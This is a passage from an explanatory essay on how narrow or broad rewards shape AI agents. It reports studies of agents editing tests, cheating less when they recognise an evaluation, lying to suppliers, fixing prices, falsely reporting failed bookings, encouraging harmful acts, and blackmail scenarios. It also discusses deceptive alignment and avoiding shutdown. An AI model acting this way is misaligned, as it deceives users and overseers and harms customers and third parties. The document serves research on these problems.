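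It is often hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by giving agents tasks they couldn't complete honestly. They took existing coding problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. They told agents to follow the instructions, so passing the tests meant cheating.

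OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks involving large codebases, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems. Honest work couldn't succeed on either set, so these rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

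Newer models have continued to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempting to cheat about 80% of the time on an early version of one set of tasks. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real software repairs, and judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but says that their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

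The latest models seem to cheat less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of tasks designed to tempt agents, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a separate report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

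Some of this improvement may come from models recognizing tests. In one task, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but there is a similar concern about the closely related Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's system card (its published account of a model's testing). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed as a result.

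### Do instructions or better tests help?

Telling an agent not to cheat sometimes works very well and sometimes makes no difference. The table includes results from *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Change | Agent | Cheating before | Cheating after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "Please do not reward hack" | o3 | 80% | 70% | METR |
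| Strictest instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, large codebases | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Anti-hacking prompt, impossible coding tasks | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Anti-hacking prompt, impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |

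METR ran each version of its prompt only 20 times, so the fall from 80% to 70% is a difference of two attempts. o3 cheated in 95% of attempts when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Letting an agent stop and report a faulty task is more promising, although it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with OpenAI's models. The agent can then finish without cheating or failing repeatedly. A trainer could give some credit for reporting a bad test, but only if the test really is bad. Otherwise the agent might learn to report every task it found difficult.

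Restricting the agent's access to the tests also reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing tests, though they could still write code that recognized particular tests. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

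When one route is blocked, agents can find another. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its agents used to reach the code-hosting site GitHub, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Penalizing cheating is riskier. METR warns that if training penalizes the cheating a monitor catches, the agent may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them.

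### High scores, work that falls short

Even without tampering with anything, an agent can score high on a narrow measure and still have weaknesses in its broader work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

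*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier summary of the project, gives some reasons why benchmarks and real work differ. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks require an agent to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. The leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few tasks can change the average a lot.

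These results come from evaluations. They show that a model can lead on narrow measures and still fall short on broader ones, but they don't show that training on narrow rewards caused the shortfall. To test that fairly, researchers would need to train one copy of a model with narrow rewards and another with broad rewards, then compare their work.

### Failures that a trainer can repair

Narrow outcomes still have a big practical advantage because trainers can often check and repair their failures. If a coding agent edits a test, the trainer can restore the original and run it again. If a refund program works only on the five test orders, trying a sixth will reveal the problem. The trainer can then fix the scoring and resume training. But if an agent rewarded for keeping customers has misled them for a year, the owner can't run the year again with better rules.

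The cheating that METR saw in 2025 was also fairly easy to spot, because the agents described what they were doing and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. Cheating is harder to detect in larger tasks. Language models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large codebases. When an undetected cheat earns reward, the agent becomes more likely to cheat in later attempts, and learning to cheat on tests can lead to wider misbehavior.

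A trainer can repair the damage from an agent's cheating, for example by restoring a test file, only if the damage stays inside the test. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

Neglect can be harder to find than tampering, because nothing in the test results looks wrong. The owner may learn about the exposed card numbers only after someone steals them. A trainer who relies on tests therefore needs to examine some of the agent's work by broader standards, as Epoch's graders did, and add tests for whatever is missing.

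## How do agents exploit broad outcomes?

If the shop owner rewards the agent for profit instead of closed tickets, the agent gains nothing by splitting tickets or writing a refund program that only recognizes its test orders. But profit also depends on what customers believe, what suppliers charge and what goes into the accounts. An agent that can influence any of these can raise its reward in ways that wouldn't work if the owner counted tickets.

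The agent could raise profit by giving better service, so that customers buy things that suit them and come back. It could also mislead customers about what they are buying, or shift costs to people outside the shop, for example by persuading a supplier to replace stock that the shop damaged. Or it could alter the accounts, perhaps by leaving out refunds.

| How the agent raises profit | Does the shop really earn more? | Is the method legitimate? | Who loses? |
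|---|---|---|---|
| Better service | Yes | Yes | Nobody, except perhaps competitors |
| Misleading customers | Yes, at least until they find out | No | Customers |
| Shifting costs to outsiders | Yes | Sometimes | Suppliers, neighbors, the public |
| Altering the accounts | No | No | The owner |

People who say that broad outcomes are harder to game could mean that these outcomes are harder to fake, are harder to raise by illegitimate means, or match what people value. Profit is fairly hard to fake, because the owner can compare the accounts with the bank balance. But the bank balance also goes up when the agent misleads a customer. And a shop can legitimately save money by closing its telephone line, but this leaves customers who can't use the website worse off.

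Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. A customer who gives five stars to flattering advice may really be satisfied, even if the advice is bad for them.

### What would an agent gain by controlling?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to find these routes before training starts. The method is to draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of the agent's decision, the things it might affect, and the reward (which the paper calls utility), with arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's main example, a system recommends posts and gets reward for clicks. One route runs directly from the posts to the clicks. Another runs from the posts to users' opinions and then to the clicks, so the system might get more reward by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks more predictable.

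An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on something, X, if its influence on X makes a difference to its reward. To test for this, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent follows its best policy, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. The incentive exists if this changes the expected reward, U, for every optimal policy:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

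Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent about a kettle that earns the shop $30. If the agent exaggerates how long the kettle lasts, the customer buys it 40% of the time, for an expected margin of $12. If the agent sent the same reply but the customer came away with the beliefs a plain description would have produced, the chance of a sale would fall to 20% and the expected margin to $6. If exaggerating is the agent's best policy, the agent has a control incentive on the customer's beliefs.

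Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to control X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision to X and from X to the reward. The owner can apply this test without knowing any of the numbers behind the diagram. If the reward is closed tickets, no chain runs through a supplier's beliefs, so the agent has nothing to gain by lying to suppliers. A broader reward, such as profit, opens this loophole because a chain runs from the agent's emails to the supplier's beliefs, to the price the supplier charges, and on to profit.

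A chain shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram doesn't show how strong each incentive is, and the designer has to know what causes what. A chain through suppliers' beliefs may not matter much if the shop's suppliers all charge fixed prices.

The same test helps distinguish manipulation from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain passes through that outcome. Suppose the agent chooses bulky packaging that fills the neighborhood's bins. If full bins don't affect profit, the agent has no incentive to fill them or to avoid filling them.

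Side effects and manipulation need nearly opposite fixes. The owner could fix the side effect by adding the bins to the reward, which would make it broader. But if the owner measured the problem by asking the neighbors, the agent would have a reason to influence their answers. To prevent manipulation, the owner has to exclude from the reward what the agent gains by influencing people.

### Rewarding only the approved routes

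Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to avoid rewarding an agent for reaching an outcome by a particular route. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. A *path-specific objective* rewards the agent for its effects on the outcome except those that pass through the delicate part. The trainer calculates what the reward would have been if the agent had taken its action but the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

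In the kettle example, the owner could treat the customer's beliefs about the kettle as delicate and use a plain product description as the default. The table compares four replies.

| Reply | Chance of a sale | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the product description (default) | 20% | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Exaggerates how long the kettle lasts | 40% | $12.00 | $6.00 |
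| Corrects a mistaken worry about safety | 35% | $10.50 | $6.00 |
| Offers next-day delivery, which costs the shop $3 per sale | 30% | $8.10 | $8.10 |

The path-specific reward favors faster delivery over exaggeration, which the ordinary reward encourages. But it also gives the agent no credit for correcting the customer's mistake, because honest information and exaggeration both work by changing what the customer believes. The owner could try to treat only false beliefs as delicate, but would then have to check which of the agent's statements are true. An owner who could do that reliably could just penalize the false ones. Path-specific objectives are therefore more useful for routes the agent never has a good reason to use, such as influencing the person who keeps the accounts.

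Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in two small simulations. In one, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. The path-specific agent is rewarded as if the person had stayed on the path, so it takes the long path. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path. It can respond to a change in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but it gains nothing by causing one.

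The other simulation was a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service. Path-specific training reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully harming the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences drifted even when a system recommended articles at random. Removing an agent's incentive to change something makes the agent safe only if it is unlikely to do harm by accident, a condition they call *stability*. They say designers can disprove stability with a single example but will find it hard to prove.

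The designer also has to draw the causal diagram, decide which parts are delicate (partly a moral question), observe those parts at least partially, and estimate how they would have developed under the default. The shop's records never include a customer who read the exaggerated reply but kept the beliefs that the plain one would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, although a simulator can. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or keeping that part fixed at its starting value.

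### Training on sales, votes and engagement

Whether an agent takes the illegitimate routes depends on what it tries in training and which attempts are rewarded. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. Training made the Qwen and Llama models more likely to write the message that most of the audience preferred. In a version called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

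El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about new products, candidates and articles for harmful content. The table gives some results for text feedback. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with the original.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
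| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The harms included populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

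The increases sound larger in the abstract because it reports them relative to low starting rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales result for Llama is particularly weak. GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times and found misrepresentation in 1.8% to 2.5% of them, so a rise to 2.6% could easily be noise.

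El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions by the original Llama and by the one trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is good evidence that success with a simulated audience can carry over to real people. Misrepresentation can't explain much of the improvement, because even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would add only about 0.3 percentage points. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, the model mostly improved in other ways.

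El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by details such as age and income rather than by biographies. The trained models won at least as often, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But on average, election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So optimizing for an audience's approval can increase deception, but how much depends on the audience and the type of deception.

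These audiences couldn't check a claim, return a product or refuse to buy from the same seller again. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications, and a broader reward such as a year's profit would include some of those penalties. In the kettle example, exaggeration adds $6 to the expected margin. If losing a customer costs $50 in future profit, exaggeration pays only when the chance of losing the customer is below 12%. Rewarding profit over a longer period therefore discourages lies that customers are likely to discover, but the agent can still profit from lies they are unlikely to discover.

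### Training on users' approval

An agent can learn to lie about its work when users rate it without seeing what it did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment that trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip.

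In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage those who would reward encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward it. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

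A simplified version of the ratings shows why. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve only of harmful advice and everyone else approves only of good advice. A model that always gives good advice gets approval 98% of the time, and one that always gives harmful advice gets it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each group the advice it approves of and get approval every time. Its average rating is only two percentage points higher than that of the model that always gives good advice, so the developer could easily mistake the change for a small improvement in quality.

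Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, and with only 2% of users vulnerable, the therapy model scored no worse than the original. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, though, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but led it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

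Because the users were simulated, this is better evidence of what training can do than of how often it happens. Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerable users to be gullible or dependent, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became too unstable to increase the harm significantly.

OpenAI has since had a similar problem with real users, when it trained a GPT-4o update partly on their ratings and the update turned out to be sycophantic. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

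The users' approval was probably sincere, so looking for fake ratings wouldn't have helped. Testing the model on more users wouldn't have helped much either, because the test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training. The testers' impressions were useful because they came from a different source.

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change should catch advice that users come to regret. But Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research that found sycophantic models make people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the benefit of others. A dependent user may keep a subscription for years and report being satisfied throughout. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer an optional mode trained and evaluated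 for long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. These measures would cover more of what matters to users, although an agent could still influence how much regret people report.

### Agents told to make money

Simulated businesses show how agents pursue a broad outcome over a longer period. In the following tests, the testers instructed the agents to pursue profit but did not train them on the profits they made.

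Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether an agent could stay coherent over a long time while running a vending machine. In its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the final bank balance. A competitive version, the Arena, puts several agents' machines in the same location.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that each model started with $500 and had a year to make as much money as it could. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The bank balances were real within the simulation, but some of the money came from cheating.

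Other models pursued their goal by colluding with competitors or undermining them. Futurism reports that a Claude model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in a later Arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other agents to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could write to their "management", but it sent the same noncommittal reply every time and never intervened.

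TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds, invented supplier bids, and broke agreements with competitors.

This conduct hasn't followed a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models, and no longer used their other deceptive practices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 again lied to suppliers. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

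If a trainer rewarded agents for their final balance, training would strengthen these tactics only to the extent that they raised that balance. The published results don't show whether they do. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but its lower profit could have another explanation. It used so much reasoning that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 and GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, though both cheated suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. A trainer could test whether a lie increased profit by rerunning the simulator with and without it and comparing the final balances.

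The tests show that current agents already try these tactics when told to pursue profit, so a trainer who rewarded profit couldn't assume that agents would take long to discover them.

Agents may also behave differently when they suspect that the people they deal with are simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details of a paper about it, including how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. Its profits suffered because it placed small orders and bargained weakly. An agent that dismisses a complaint as a test question might well treat a real customer better, but it might also behave worse in a real shop than in a test where it thinks someone is watching.

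Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids this problem by having agents run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, which closed off some bad routes to profit. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Its low spending may have been sensible, but rewarding profit over those 77 hours would have taught the agents to run businesses by doing very little.

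## Does the breadth of the reward shape the goals an agent learns?

An agent that learned to do very little in those businesses might have the goal of protecting the owner's money, or just a habit of inaction. Its score would be the same either way. The difference would appear only when the agent ran a business that needed investment.

An agent can learn to pursue something other than what its trainer rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes agents that were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When a later test had more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they mostly couldn't use, because they had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

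Ngo and colleagues say that a policy has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favored outcome. A goal is *broadly scoped* if it applies over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unfamiliar situations. A policy may or may not learn a broadly scoped goal, whether its reward is broad or narrow.

### From distant rewards to long-range goals

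Their rule of thumb is that, all else equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. If the shop owner scores the agent on the number of tickets it closes each day, an agent that cares only about today can do very well. If the owner scores it on a year's profit, that agent will neglect suppliers and returning customers, and an agent that plans further ahead will score higher. Rewarding distant results should therefore favor goals that extend at least as far into the future as those results.

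Long-range goals make resources more useful. Suppose the agent can give up $400 of profit now to win a larger budget, which will then earn an extra $50 a week. This loses $200 if the agent's goal covers four weeks, but gains $2,200 if it covers a year. The same reasoning applies to persuading the owner to give it more authority, or not to replace it. Ngo and colleagues add that an agent might learn to value resources for their own sake because so many real tasks require them, which would be the key-collecting mistake on a larger scale.

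A long-range goal can also be harder for training to correct. Suppose the owner rewards profit, but the agent has come to value sales at any price. If it cares only about today's sales, it will offer huge discounts during training and score badly, and training will change its goal. If it cares about sales over many years and understands that it is in training, it might keep its discounts small until training ends so that its goal isn't changed. This is called *deceptive alignment*.

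In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worry most about agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. If people could withhold such an agent's reward, the agent would have a strong incentive to take away their control. They propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the lead author's research center, explains that testers can't easily find out whether an agent would escape human control without giving it a chance to do so. The proposed ban depends on how well an agent plans, so training on narrow outcomes wouldn't exempt an agent that plans far ahead.

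Narrow training might produce such an agent anyway. Ngo and colleagues think that broadly scoped goals are most likely to arise when agents generalize beyond their training. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler for a network to represent than one with a limit, so an agent trained on ten-minute episodes could learn "keep customers happy". Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, and their examples mostly come from systems much weaker than today's.

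### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical result behind part of this argument and illustrates it with Pac-Man. The player can die to a ghost at once, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is worth the most in the other four, so an agent that picks the most valuable outcome stays alive under most of them.

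A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if rearranging its settings, such as the values of the outcomes, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B. Suppose that for every arrangement that leads to A, there are n others that lead to B, with no overlap between these groups of n. The theorem then says that, among all the rearrangements:

number favoring B ≥ n × number favoring A

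In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, and 4 ≥ 2 × 2. B is often larger because an agent that stays alive or gains resources can still reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call moving to a position with more reachable outcomes "power-seeking".

The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal, or even to have a goal, since an agent that picks an outcome at random also qualifies. This generality makes "power-seeking" a weaker term than it sounds, because it includes actions like walking out of the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge.

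The result does bear on the choice between near and distant rewards. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first move is down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first move, and there are five possible moves, most ways of arranging the rewards among the moves favor one that kills the player. If the reward depends on what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most arrangements favor staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if trainers can retarget it only from one action to another.

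The theorem doesn't show how likely a real trainer is to end up with a power-seeking agent. It counts every rearrangement equally, while trainers choose rewards deliberately and can pick one of the minority that don't favor power. It also doesn't show which goals training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, and that most of those goals would favor power, but they call this step speculation.

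### Does the reward become the goal?

Cohen and colleagues' example assumes that the agent wants its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally won't want reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task when it could do only one.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's decisions at those moments are presumably about trash, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash and pick it up. When the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about it. A robot that values tidiness also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would make it care less about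 trash.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim.

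Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by asking which action will earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor thinking about reward over time. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, answered that an agent might come to care about the task before this happens, then avoid trying anything that would change what it cares about. But Byrnes also suggested softening Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* pursue reward. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Byrnes's account works best if reward and task completion differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward. If they always differ slightly, as they do when people rate an agent's work, the agent can nearly always score a little higher by thinking about the ratings.

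Finnveden's point seems right, and it counts against using narrow outcomes as training targets. If the owner rewards tickets closed, the agent will often have to choose between closing a ticket and solving the customer's problem, and each time training will favor closing the ticket. A reward for total profit would conflict less often with what the owner wants, although the agent could still learn to care about the accounts instead of the business. So a broad reward may make the agent more likely to plan far ahead but less likely to fixate on the measure. This is an inference from the argument, and nobody in the exchange tested it.

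Turner's argument applies to methods like the one in the training formula given earlier, and Turner says that starting with a pretrained language model could change the conclusion. The argument also only partly eases concerns about agents seeking power, because an agent that cares about trash for years to come has the same reasons to avoid shutdown as one that cares about reward.

### Christiano's case for short horizons

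Christiano has proposed keeping an agent's aims close to those of the person it is helping. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano's essay on Arbital, contrasts two kinds of AI system that learn what someone wants. An ambitious system learns the person's preferences about the very long term and could pursue them after the person's death, perhaps through subgoals the person would never have chosen. A narrow system learns what the person is currently trying to do, such as schedule an appointment. Christiano considers the narrow approach relatively tractable but doubts whether it would be enough.

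In narrow reinforcement learning, as Christiano uses the term, a person scores each of the agent's choices by how reasonable it seems, which is a form of process supervision. Rewarding an agent for the number of tickets it closes targets a narrow outcome, but it isn't narrow reinforcement learning, because nobody judges how the agent closed them.

The advantage of narrow reinforcement learning is that scoring errors are less likely to lead to a high reward for an extreme action. Suppose the shop's agent considers taking out a loan in the owner's name. Under a reward for profit, the loan scores well if it makes money. Under narrow reinforcement learning, an owner who sees the loan application gives it a low score, regardless of what the loan might have earned.

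This advantage shrinks if the owner approves whatever seems likely to raise profit. The agent then learns to do things that look profitable, including gathering resources, so the long-range incentive returns through the owner's predictions. An owner who judges without waiting for results will also miss good strategies, as Silver and Sutton warned. Christiano's proposed solution is for people to use many copies of the current agent as assistants when they judge its successor, and to repeat this with each new version. It depends on good judgement surviving every round. (MONA, a later training method that also limits the horizon, relies on human foresight too.)

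### When cheating on tests spreads

Narrow rewards often reinforce a means, such as passing tests, as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple example in which adding even a little reward for a means leads to very poor results as measured by the true goal. There is also evidence that a narrow reward can affect how an agent behaves in completely different situations.

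In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from cheating to other kinds of misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

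In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 impossible coding problems modeled on ImpossibleBench. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or hard-coding the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. A control version of the tasks closed every loophole.

They then tested how the trained models behaved in other settings. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from introducing a system for detecting misaligned AI. In another, the model worked at a trading firm that would expand its role if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could invent a violation. An automated auditor also tested the models in a wide range of other conversations. The overall score was the average of ten measures of misalignment, where 0 is best.

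| Training | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Cheating possible | Rose as the model learned to cheat; final scores of 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Cheating possible, and the prompt says it is acceptable | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| Loopholes closed | No comparable rise |
| Documents approving of cheating, then training with cheating possible | Final scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

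The second row shows a technique called *inoculation prompting*. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behavior in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't start misbehaving in other ways. Inoculation prompting was also the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

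The effects of such a remedy are hard to predict, as the fourth row shows. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Asking an agent about its values may therefore reveal little about how further training will change it.

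The reward in every row was for passing tests, so narrowness alone can't explain the differences. The results also depended on whether the model could cheat and what the prompt implied about cheating. Closing loopholes in a narrow reward may therefore help prevent a model from learning bad goals, as well as from writing bad code.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating gave no misaligned answers on the study's main measure, though it showed some other misaligned behavior. The effect might have been weaker because the model learned from examples instead of discovering cheats on its own. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which inoculation prompting made no measurable difference.

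### When good behavior spreads

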